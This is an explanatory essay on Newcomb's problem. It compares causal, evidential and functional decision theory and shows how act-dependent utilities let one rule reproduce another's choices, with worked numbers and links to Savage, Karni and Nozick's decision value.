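# Explaining Newcomb-like choices by a decision rule or by values placed on the act itself

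## Newcomb's problem, two decision rules and what an observer sees

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In most decision theories, an agent should weigh how good each possible result would be by how probable that result is, but the theories differ on which probability to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs results by how probable the act would make them through its effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs them by their probability given that the agent performs the act. The two rules nearly always agree in everyday choices. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, where an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

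An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem may follow EDT, or it may follow CDT and value taking one box for its own sake, much as a person may refuse a bribe without calculating the consequences. Both explanations predict the same choice, so that choice alone doesn't show which rule the agent follows. Whether any of an agent's choices can distinguish the two explanations depends on what we allow the agent to care about.

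### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a fact that affects the result but is not caused by the act. An outcome is what results from the act and the state together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these with a walker who may take an umbrella or leave it at home (the acts) while it either rains or stays dry (the states). The outcomes are staying dry while carrying an umbrella, staying dry with free hands, and getting soaked.

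The description also needs the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which measure how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. Suppose the walker has credence 0.6 in rain and assigns utility 0 to getting soaked, 5 to walking dry with the umbrella, and 10 to walking dry without it. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. CDT and EDT agree here because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives evidence of it.

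Utility in this sense measures only preference. It need not track money or self-interest, and someone who would rather give a sum to charity than spend it on dinners has a higher utility for giving. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. If the walker's utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

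### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent stands before a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice, then put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now changes the contents. The agent knows all this, and it knows how often the predictor is right, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets at 99%.

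| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a produces in state s. Write P(s) for the agent's credence in s, and P(s | a) for its credence in s given that it performs a. With the sums running over all the states, the two rules are:

EDT value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

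CDT value of a = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Under each rule, the agent picks the act with the highest value, and the rules differ only in the weight on each state. The second formula is this simple because the act cannot influence the states. CDT has other versions, some of which use the probability of statements such as "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows that they lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

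Let utility equal the number of dollars, and take the 99% predictor. Under EDT the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under CDT the agent uses a single credence p that the opaque box is full, whichever act it is considering:

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

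Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever the value of p. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes both boxes, whether it is almost sure the opaque one is full or almost sure it is empty.

The conflict does not need a predictor anywhere near 99%. For a predictor that is right with probability R, whichever act the agent chooses, EDT favours one-boxing when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

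The right-hand side equals 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000, so the condition becomes R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor slightly more accurate than a coin toss meets this condition. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the larger prize is reduced to $10,000, the threshold rises to 0.55.

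Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one. The low accuracy also matters to Neal because ordinary statistics could achieve it. A well-funded predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, record how each category tends to choose, and predict accordingly.

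### Dominance

The usual argument for two-boxing is based on dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in at least one state and worse in none. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so it dominates taking only the opaque box.

But dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she should not study for an exam because not studying is more fun whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state when it depends on what she does. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts. For CDT, this means that the act has no causal influence on the state, while for EDT it means that the act leaves the state's probability unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the choice has no causal influence on the contents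 of the opaque box but does change the probability of what is in it, so a defender of EDT sees the two-boxer as repeating the student's mistake.

Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the people who left with a thousand could not have won a million, because their opaque box was already empty when they chose. They add that a friend who could see into the box and wanted the agent to get as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether or not the million was there.

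### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's problem can be posed without a predictor. Lewis puts two people in separate rooms and offers each of them $1,000. If one declines the thousand, the other receives $1,000,000. If both decline, each gets a million; if both accept, each gets a thousand; and if only one accepts, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which declining counts as cooperating and accepting counts as defecting. Each person faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with "the other declines" in place of "the predictor forecast one-boxing".

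The other person could instead be a copy, someone who reasons the same way from the same considerations. Neither can influence the other, so defecting still dominates. An agent that follows CDT defects, its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. An agent that follows EDT treats its own cooperation as strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it cooperates and both get $1 million.

The copy need not be exact. The same textbook chapter gives a version with prison terms: 5 years each if both confess, 1 year each if both stay silent, and 8 years for a silent prisoner whose partner confesses and goes free. With credence 0.8 that the partner will choose the same way, the EDT value of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, and that of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4. People seldom meet a near-exact copy of themselves, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in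 *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems might often do so, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code and weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, and it counts every copy or accurate model of that procedure as giving the same output. The agent therefore takes one box and cooperates with its copy, as an agent following EDT would, but for a different reason.

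### The observer's position

All these examples start with the rule, the credences and the utilities, and derive the choice from them. An observer has to work backwards from the choice. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces a philosophical tradition of inferring what an agent believes and wants from what it does, which Donald Davidson called "radical interpretation". Davidson held that this is possible only if the observer assumes that the agent's attitudes are rationally coherent. That usually means taking the decision rule for granted, but here the rule is also unknown.

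In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the separation explicit in a formal model with separate variables for the agent's act, the decision theory it follows, and its picture of the world. An observer of Newcomb's problem sees the act and knows the payoffs, but cannot see the agent's decision theory or utilities.

The agent's beliefs are also hidden, and they alone can mislead an observer. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. If it might be the simulation, its choice might cause the million to go into the box, so an agent that follows CDT and wants only money would take one box. To separate this issue from the question about utilities, suppose that the agent believes the original description of the problem, in which it cannot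 influence the contents of the boxes, and that the observer knows the agent believes this.

The econometric concept of identifiability describes what the observer can then learn. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines two structures as observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, and a feature of a structure as identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. Here, a structure is a decision rule paired with a utility function, and the feature of interest is the rule. The observer starts with a list of candidate rules, a set of observed choices, and a class of admissible utility functions, meaning those the observer is prepared to ascribe to the agent. The rule is identifiable if all pairs of a listed rule and an admissible utility function that fit the observed choices contain the same rule.

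In the narrowest case, the only candidate rules are CDT and EDT, and utility is simply the number of dollars. If an agent takes one box when the predictor is 99% accurate, an observer can tell from that single act that the agent follows EDT, because CDT cannot produce that choice. If FDT is also a candidate, the act no longer identifies the rule, since both EDT and FDT fit.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two clear boxes, the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that follows EDT and sees both boxes full takes both, because it already knows what they contain and its choice gives it no further evidence. An agent that follows CDT also takes both, while one that follows FDT leaves the thousand. Someone who saw the agent's choice in both the original problem and the variant, with both boxes full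 in the variant, could tell the three rules apart.

All of this depends on which utilities are allowed. An outcome-only utility, such as dollars, takes the same value whenever the payoffs are the same, whichever act produced them. An act-dependent utility may differ between two acts even when their payoffs are equal. If act-dependent utilities are allowed, CDT can again explain one-boxing, because the agent may value the act of taking one box at more than the thousand dollars it gives up.

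A closely related difficulty arises in machine learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. They find that several objectives typically fit the same behaviour, even when the observer assumes a rule linking objectives to behaviour. If the observer does not know the rule either, still more explanations could fit.

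Philosophers avoid the difficulty by stipulating what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility throughout. In the textbook chapter, the question is what one should do if one wants as much money as possible and has no other relevant desires, and the prisoners care only about their own sentences. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that a participant's utility depends solely on the money obtained. These stipulations are proper because the question is what an agent with those desires ought to do, and the desires can be chosen as freely as the sums in the boxes.

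An observer cannot stipulate what a real agent wants. Neal concedes that one cannot rule out a real participant with bizarre desires, but ordinary desires could also explain the choices. A person who leaves the thousand behind may dislike looking greedy. A prisoner who stays silent may care what happens to the partner, or may object to betrayal whatever its consequences. An observer who assumes that such an agent wants only money, or only a short prison sentence, can infer its decision rule, but the inference is no better than the assumption. The observer cannot get that assumption from the choices themselves, because interpreting them already requires it.

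## How an act-dependent utility reproduces the choices of another rule

We can make a CDT agent one-box without changing its credences by letting its utilities depend on the act as well as the payoff. Several kinds of utility function do this, and they differ in how much of an EDT agent's behaviour they reproduce.

The original utility u equals the number of dollars, and the act-dependent utility u* replaces it. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts with credence 0.5 in each prediction. Under EDT, one-boxing has a value of 990,000 and two-boxing has a value of 11,000. Under CDT, the values are 500,000 and 501,000, respectively.

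### Utility 1 for the chosen act

The crudest method gives utility 1 to whichever act the agent chose and 0 to every other act, in all states. An act's CDT value is an average of its utilities, weighted by credences that add up to 1, so the chosen act has a CDT value of 1 and the others have a CDT value of 0. If the agent took one box, an observer who ascribes these utilities to it can say that it followed CDT.

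The proof does not depend on the payoffs, the predictor or the rule that produced the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. An agent with that rule would take one box if its options were named "one-boxing" and "two-boxing", and the same utilities would make it count as a follower of CDT. In machine learning, a reward function that rewards an agent for whatever the observer saw it do works in the same way. The observer has to see the choice before writing down the utilities, so the method cannot predict choices. It also loses all information about how strongly an EDT agent prefers one act to the other.

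### A bonus for each act

An observer who knows the agent's credences can do better by calculating what EDT would recommend and building the answer into the utilities. For each act, let the bonus b be the difference between its two expected utilities:

b(a) = EDT value of a − CDT value of a

u*(a, s) = u(a, s) + b(a)

The bonus for an act is the same in every state, so averaging over the states leaves it unchanged:

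Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) + b(a)] = CDT value of a + b(a) = EDT value of a

For one-boxing, the bonus b is 990,000 − 500,000 = +490,000. For two-boxing, it is 11,000 − 501,000 = −490,000. With these bonuses, CDT gives each act the same value that EDT gave it with plain dollars, so it reproduces the margin between the acts as well as the choice. The method can imitate any rule that gives each act a finite value. To imitate FDT, for example, the FDT value replaces the EDT value in the calculation of b.

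The two bonuses are equal in size here only because the agent's credence in each prediction is 0.5. With credence 0.9 that the opaque box is full, they would be +90,000 and −890,000. The difference between them, which is all that affects the choice, is 980,000 in both cases.

### Rescaling each outcome

The remaining method multiplies the utility of each act-state pair by the ratio of the probability that EDT uses to the probability that CDT uses:

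u*(a, s) = u(a, s) × P(s | a) / P(s)

When CDT multiplies this by P(s), the two P(s) terms cancel:

Σ P(s) × u(a, s) × P(s | a) / P(s) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s) = EDT value of a

In Newcomb's problem, the ratio is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 when the prediction matches the act and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 when it does not. The CDT value of one-boxing is then 0.5 × 1,980,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 990,000, and the CDT value of two-boxing is 0.5 × 20,020 + 0.5 × 1,980 = 11,000.

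| Utility function | One box, full | One box, empty | Both boxes, full | Both boxes, empty | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 for the chosen act | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus for each act | 1,490,000 | 490,000 | 511,000 | −489,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Rescaled outcomes | 1,980,000 | 0 | 20,020 | 1,980 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

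The bonuses and the rescaling produce the same values but describe very different agents. With the bonuses, the agent still values a full box at 1,000,000 more than an empty one, whichever act it performs. It values money in the ordinary way but also places a high value on one-boxing itself. One-boxing is now better in both states, so the dominance argument supports it instead of two-boxing.

The bonus is a much more believable account of the agent's psychology than rescaling, because rescaling distorts how the agent values money, and the distortion depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1,000,000 to all four dollar utilities should change nothing, and EDT's preferences do stay the same. But after rescaling, two-boxing has utility 40,020 if the opaque box is full and 1,981,980 if it is empty, so the observer would now be describing an agent that takes both boxes and hopes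 the opaque one is empty.

### Making EDT imitate CDT

All three methods also work in the other direction. An EDT agent will take both boxes if two-boxing has utility 1 and one-boxing has utility 0 in every state. Since P(s | a) also adds up to 1 over the states, the expected utilities under EDT are 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing.

Reversing the subtraction, so that b is the CDT value minus the EDT value, makes EDT with bonuses reproduce the CDT values. One-boxing then has a bonus of −490,000 and two-boxing a bonus of +490,000. EDT assigns 990,000 − 490,000 = 500,000 to one-boxing and 11,000 + 490,000 = 501,000 to two-boxing.

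Rescaling in this direction multiplies each utility by P(s) / P(s | a). The utility of taking both boxes when the opaque one is full becomes 1,001,000 × 0.5/0.01 = 50,050,000. It has to be this large because EDT weights the outcome by only 0.01.

If the predictor never errs, that weight, P(full | two-boxing), is zero and the method fails. The ratio would require division by zero, and no finite utility for the outcome can help, because EDT multiplies it by zero. The value of two-boxing then comes only from the state in which the box is empty, where the rescaled utility is 1,000 × 0.5/1 = 500. One-boxing has a value of 500,000, so the EDT agent still takes one box. CDT would have added 500,500 to the value of two-boxing for the state in which the box is full.

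Bonuses can make EDT match CDT even when the predictor is perfect. The EDT values are then 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, while the CDT values are still 500,000 and 501,000. Adding bonuses of −500,000 for one-boxing and +500,000 for two-boxing makes the EDT values equal the CDT values. This works because a bonus applies to an act in every state, and EDT always gives weight to at least one state.

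An observer cannot calculate a bonus from the EDT value of an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, because that value is undefined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, P(s | a) is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a, which in this case is zero. An agent certain that it will take both boxes therefore has no EDT value for one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for this case when they say that EDT recommends one-boxing.

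### How large a bonus must be

A much smaller bonus is enough to change the choice if it doesn't also have to match the margin. For a CDT agent, two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 whatever its credences, so any bonus above 1,000 for one-boxing makes it take one box. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is ahead by 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000, so it takes both boxes only if two-boxing has a bonus above 979,000. These two amounts add up to 980,000, the difference between the bonuses that reproduce the full values.

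So a CDT agent with a mild liking for one-boxing behaves like an EDT agent, but an EDT agent needs an enormous liking for two-boxing to behave like a CDT agent. The contrast comes from the stakes and the predictor's accuracy. With accuracy R, the bonus that an EDT agent needs for two-boxing is anything above

2,000,000 × R − 1,001,000

The required bonus is 199,000 when the predictor is right 60% of the time and 1,000 when it is right 50.1% of the time. At 50.1%, both rules require the same bonus.

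The order can even reverse, so that the EDT agent needs a smaller bonus than the CDT agent to match the other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with prison terms from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, confessing saves a prisoner 1 year if the partner stays silent and 3 years if the partner confesses. A CDT agent with credence 0.5 in each therefore needs a bonus for silence worth just over 2 years. The EDT values of silence and confession were −2.4 and −4, so an EDT agent needs a bonus for confessing worth just over 1.6 years.

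### The value term in Lewis's formula

One might object that a causal theory should value an act only for what it brings about, so that an agent with an act bonus does not really follow CDT. The usual formulas contain no such restriction. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares the versions of CDT that its founders proposed. David Lewis's version, from 1981, is

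CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The two dependency hypotheses in Newcomb's problem are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

V(A and K) is the value the agent places on performing A when K is true. Lewis assigns values to possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and defines the value of any proposition as an average over the worlds where it is true. Each world includes the agent's act, so V can be higher for one-boxing than the money alone would make it, and the bonus of 490,000 can be included without changing the formula. The hypotheses K are defined in causal terms, but this does not restrict what the agent may value.

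According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions by Robert Stalnaker and Brian Skyrms also attach utility to the act together with the state. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version values outcomes alone, but Gallow shows that it agrees with Lewis's when it is settled what each act would lead to, each outcome combines an act with a state, and each outcome determines everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about one-boxing as such, one-boxing and two-boxing cannot lead to the same outcome.

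Textbook examples use utilities of this kind without comment. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a smoker who believes that smoking does not cause cancer and that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Without cancer, smoking has utility 1 and abstaining 0. With cancer, smoking has utility −9 and abstaining −10. Smoking adds 1 in either case, which has the form of an act bonus and is the CDT agent's only reason to smoke. The formula gives the same answer if the extra 1 is a value placed on the act or, as it may instead, stands for pleasure, which is an effect of smoking.

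### The parallel with state-dependent utility

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both credences and utilities from an agent's preferences. The credences are unique only if we assume that a given payoff has the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that no choice could refute this assumption, and proves that without it infinitely many sets of credences fit the same preferences.

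The proof resembles the rescaling of outcomes. We can choose any positive number γ(s) for each state s. We then divide the utility of every payoff in s by γ(s), multiply the credence in s by γ(s), and divide all the credences by a common number so that they add up to 1. γ(s) cancels in each product of credence and utility, so only the common division changes the expected utilities. It changes them all by the same factor, so the agent ranks the bets as before.

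Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. This person may have credence 0.5 in rain and value money equally in both kinds of weather. They may instead have credence 0.75 in rain and value money a third as much on a wet day as on a dry one, because 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 × 1. We can infer the products of probability and utility from the choices, but not how to divide each product into its two factors.

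In Newcomb's problem, weighting u(a, s) by P(s | a) gives the same product as weighting the rescaled utility u*(a, s) = u(a, s) × P(s | a) / P(s) by P(s). An observer who knows the agent's credences therefore cannot tell whether the agent uses P(s | a) or P(s) as weights. Savage's observer has a different problem, since he assumes the decision rule but cannot determine the credences. Assuming that utility depends only on the payoff would remove the ambiguity in both cases.

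Economists have looked for weaker assumptions that would achieve the same result. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences an agent would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them. However, *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) points out that the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so this system does not guarantee a unique answer. The same paper says that a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

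Jacques Drèze instead studied agents who can influence the states they bet on. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager betting on whether her own employee will get a promotion. A bet that pays her $100 if the employee gets it also gives her a reason to grant it. Drèze and Karni both hold that such influence lets an observer recover an agent's beliefs even when utility depends on the state, but Baccelli argues that in general it does not.

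Drèze assumes that the actions agents use to exert their influence have no utility or disutility of their own. Karni allows them to have some, and this is the disagreement between the two that matters most for Newcomb's problem. In return, Karni assumes that the observer can see the actions, as the observer in Newcomb's problem can.

In Karni's model, a patient might choose a diet and an insurance policy together, and the probability of each state of health depends on the diet. To find these probabilities, Karni looks for bets whose payoffs exactly offset the good or harm of each state of health. The model also assumes that, in a given state of health, the intensity of the patient's preferences between sums of money does not vary with the diet. With this assumption, the probabilities are unique, but it limits how far an action may alter the agent's tastes. The method also requires observing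 a much wider range of choices.

### One problem or every problem

Two descriptions that fit the same choices may imply different choices later. Karni notes that an insurer who attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to a client may predict the client's present choices correctly but make wrong predictions once new information arrives. The insurer might then offer a policy that the client accepts but that creates the wrong incentives for the client.

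The constructions above prove the weak claim that, for each decision problem, there is some utility function with which one rule, CDT or EDT, makes the choice that the other makes. They do not prove the strong claim that a single utility function achieves this in all problems, because both the bonuses and the rescaled utilities depend on P(s | a) and P(s), which change from problem to problem.

If utility can depend only on the act, the state and the payoff, the strong claim is false. Suppose two versions of Newcomb's problem have the same boxes and the same credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full, but the predictor is right 99% of the time in the first and only half the time in the second. An EDT agent that wants only money takes one box in the first version and both in the second, where its choice is no evidence of what the opaque box contains. CDT uses only P(s) and u*, which are the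 same in both versions, so CDT must rank the two acts the same way in both, and no single u* can make it match EDT.

The reverse imitation fails too. In another case from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take a red, a green or a transparent box, and the contents depend on a prediction:

| | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
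| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

When an agent has equal credence in the three predictions, the CDT value is about 103 for red and 100 for each of the other options, so CDT recommends red. If the agent comes to expect to take red, its credence that red was predicted rises, say to 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the other predictions. The CDT value is then 121 for green and 115 for red, so CDT recommends green. The predictor's accuracy given each act can stay the same throughout. If it does, the EDT values also stay the same for any fixed u*, so EDT cannot switch from red to green as CDT does.

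The weak claim is correspondingly easy to establish. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. With enough ingenuity, one can find utilities that make both choices maximize expected utility. Psychologists instead look for biases and habits that interfere with the pursuit of what people want. Meacham and Weisberg also stress that an agent whose preferences fit a formula need not be using it, just as a cash machine would fit the description of a tireless human bank teller without being one.

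An observer can keep the strong claim by letting utility depend on more than the act, the state and the payoff. If the outcome also records the predictor's accuracy and the agent's credences, a single utility function can include the right bonus for every problem. Critics object that such descriptions would make any behaviour fit the theory. In Newcomb's problem, the bonus for one-boxing would have to exceed the bonus for two-boxing by 1,000,000 × (2R − 1). This difference is zero for a predictor that guesses at random and grows by 20,000 with each percentage point of accuracy. A person who simply liked taking one box would have no reason to like it more when the predictor improved. The CDT agent's supposed taste for one-boxing would have to follow the strength of the evidence exactly, so the utility function would have to include the calculation that is explicit in EDT.

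## What it means to value an act for its own sake

We can use a test for goals from Nozick's *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) to distinguish what an agent really cares about from values assigned only to reproduce another rule's choices. Someone pursuing a goal would change course if their present act stopped leading to it, and would tend to ignore options that could not achieve it. They would carry on as before if a mere side effect of the act disappeared.

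An act-dependent utility describes a real concern if we can name the feature of the act that the agent values without first working out what another decision rule recommends, and if the agent's choices follow that feature when circumstances change. Giving utility 1 to whatever the agent chose fails this test because it names no feature. The bonus of 490,000 for one-boxing fails because we have to recalculate it whenever the predictor's accuracy changes. A liking for one-boxing worth $5,000 passes, because a CDT agent with that liking takes one box when the clear box holds $4,000 and both when it holds $6,000, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

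### Four things an agent might value

The simplest case is valuing a type of act. A prisoner may stay silent because she thinks it wrong to betray a partner, and accept three extra years in prison to avoid doing so. She doesn't care what her silence stands for or what anyone could learn from it, so a constant act bonus for staying silent describes her well.

An agent may instead value the reasoning behind an act. Imagine someone who takes both boxes and is proud of having followed the dominance argument while others were tempted by the million. If she had taken both boxes because of a coin toss, she would have had the same money but no pride. Nozick points out a difficulty with including this kind of value in the outcomes. Once the pride is part of the payoff, it becomes another reason to take both boxes, so she no longer acts on dominance alone, and the act may lose the value we have just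 given it.

An act's symbolic value comes from what it stands for. Nozick's examples include duels fought to maintain honour and compulsive hand-washing that symbolises the removal of guilt. He also suggests that minimum wage laws may symbolise helping the poor. One sign of a symbolic motive is that people keep supporting such a law despite strong evidence that it does not have the intended effect. A reformer who wants to replace the law may therefore have to find another policy that symbolises the same thing equally well.

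Finally, an agent may value what the act reveals about the agent. Some Calvinists believed that God had already chosen whom to save, and that a devout and industrious life was a sign of having been chosen but could not affect the choice. Someone who works hard to have that sign faces a kind of Newcomb's problem, with salvation in place of the million and the pleasures of idleness in place of the thousand.

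This motive is hard to distinguish from EDT. Suppose that salvation has utility 100, and that the believer's credence in it is 0.8 if he works and 0.3 if he is idle. Leaving aside the pleasures of idleness, EDT gives work a value of 80 and idleness a value of 30. A believer who follows CDT knows that work cannot save him, but he enjoys feeling confident of salvation. If that enjoyment is worth 100 times his credence after he has acted, work causes enjoyment worth 80 and idleness causes enjoyment worth 30. The two believers agree whatever the credences are. Enjoyment of good news is therefore an ordinary taste that does grow with the strength of the evidence, as the calculated bonuses had to.

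The two believers would choose differently in some other cases. If a drug would erase all memory of his conduct before he could enjoy it, the CDT believer would lose his reason to work, while the EDT believer would still prefer to be the sort of person who works. Only the CDT believer would want a drug that produced the confidence directly. Nozick accepts that such enjoyment is a real effect of the act, but warns against treating it as a reason to hold the belief.

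### Nozick's decision value

Nozick's proposal, which also appears in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), allows several of these motives to operate together. The decision value of an act A is

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is the act's causal expected utility (its CDT value), EEU is its evidential expected utility (its EDT value), and SU is its symbolic utility. The three W terms are weights, and the agent chooses the act with the highest total. Nozick first introduces the weights on CDT and EDT as degrees of confidence in each theory, then makes the bolder claim that both theories capture legitimate reasons and that the weights measure how strong each theory's reasons are. The weights need not add up to 1 and may differ between kinds of decision, and Nozick has no theory of how large they should be.

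The argument for mixing the theories comes from varying the $1,000 in the clear box. Call this sum X, and suppose the predictor is still 99% accurate. The EDT value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is X + $10,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing as long as X is below $980,000. CDT recommends two-boxing however small X is. Yet Nozick thinks few people would take both boxes for one extra dollar, and few would be comfortable leaving $900,000 behind. If people change their choice as X changes, they do not fully trust either theory's argument.

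A weighted sum predicts such a change. With no symbolic utility, and with Wc and We adding up to 1, one-boxing leads by

We × (980,000 − X) − Wc × X = 980,000 × We − X

A mixed agent with We = 0.1 takes one box until X reaches $98,000. A CDT agent with a fixed bonus of 98,000 for one-boxing does the same, and one-boxing leads by 98,000 − X for both agents at every X. So the switching that Nozick describes doesn't favor a mixture of theories over a plain liking for one-boxing. Varying the predictor's accuracy would be more informative. With a 60% predictor, the mixed agent would switch at $20,000, while the agent with the fixed bonus would still switch at $98,000. Nozick also reports no experiment and relies on a sense of what most people would do.

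Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, suggest another reason why people might switch to taking both boxes when the opaque one becomes transparent. They think the causal structure of Newcomb's problem is unclear. If the box sits on a distant stage, someone is thumping around underneath, and the predictor also works as a magician, it would be rash to bet a million dollars that one's choice has no influence on the contents. They would take one box while in such doubt, but both if they could see inside, because they would then be sure that nothing they did could change the contents.

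Their explanation can produce the same numbers as Nozick's. If a CDT agent has credence 0.1 that its choice influences the contents, and the influence would be as strong as the predictor's record suggests, then its CDT value for each act is 0.1 times the original EDT value plus 0.9 times the original CDT value, just as if it had given EDT a weight of 0.1 and CDT a weight of 0.9.

Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick that it would be irrational to have complete confidence in any single decision principle. They regard expected utility reasoning as a heuristic, like avoiding mushrooms after a meal that made one ill, and compare Newcomb's problem to an incompleteness theorem for decision theory. But their argument supports less than Nozick claims, because doubt about which principle suits a situation is a reason to hedge only while the doubt lasts. They think it is uncontroversial that someone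 walking out of the door with the sealed opaque box should accept an extra thousand if offered it. If the predictor had forecast this last decision, an agent that gave EDT a weight of 0.1 would refuse the thousand, even if the agent was certain that the contents were fixed.

Nozick also gives an argument that does not depend on intuitions about the sums. He imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of CDT or EDT. If the future will bring many Newcomb's problems with large prizes, CDT itself recommends the EDT pill, because the predictors will then fill the boxes. If the future will instead bring many cases in which EDT agents give up real benefits to avoid bad signs, EDT itself recommends the CDT pill. Nozick concludes that there may be no principle that is best in every world. The argument shows that the best disposition depends on the environment, but an agent could accept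 that and still think that one theory gives the right answer in each particular choice.

### Different weights, same choice

Even if Nozick is right about how people should choose, we can learn little about the weights from their choices. The table uses the original $1,000 and a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. The agent in the last row assigns a symbolic utility of 979,000 to one-boxing and 0 to two-boxing.

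| Agent | Wc | We | Ws | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely evidential | 0 | 1 | 0 | 990,000 | 11,000 | 979,000 |
| Almost purely causal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 504,900 | 496,100 | 8,800 |
| Causal and symbolic | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 504,790 | 495,990 | 8,800 |

All three take one box. The last two favor it by the same margin, although one gives some weight to the evidence and the other gives none. If Wc and We add up to 1 and nothing is symbolic, any We above 1/980, or about 0.1%, leads to one-boxing because the stakes are so lopsided. The symbolic term is also ambiguous, because doubling Ws and halving every symbolic utility changes nothing.

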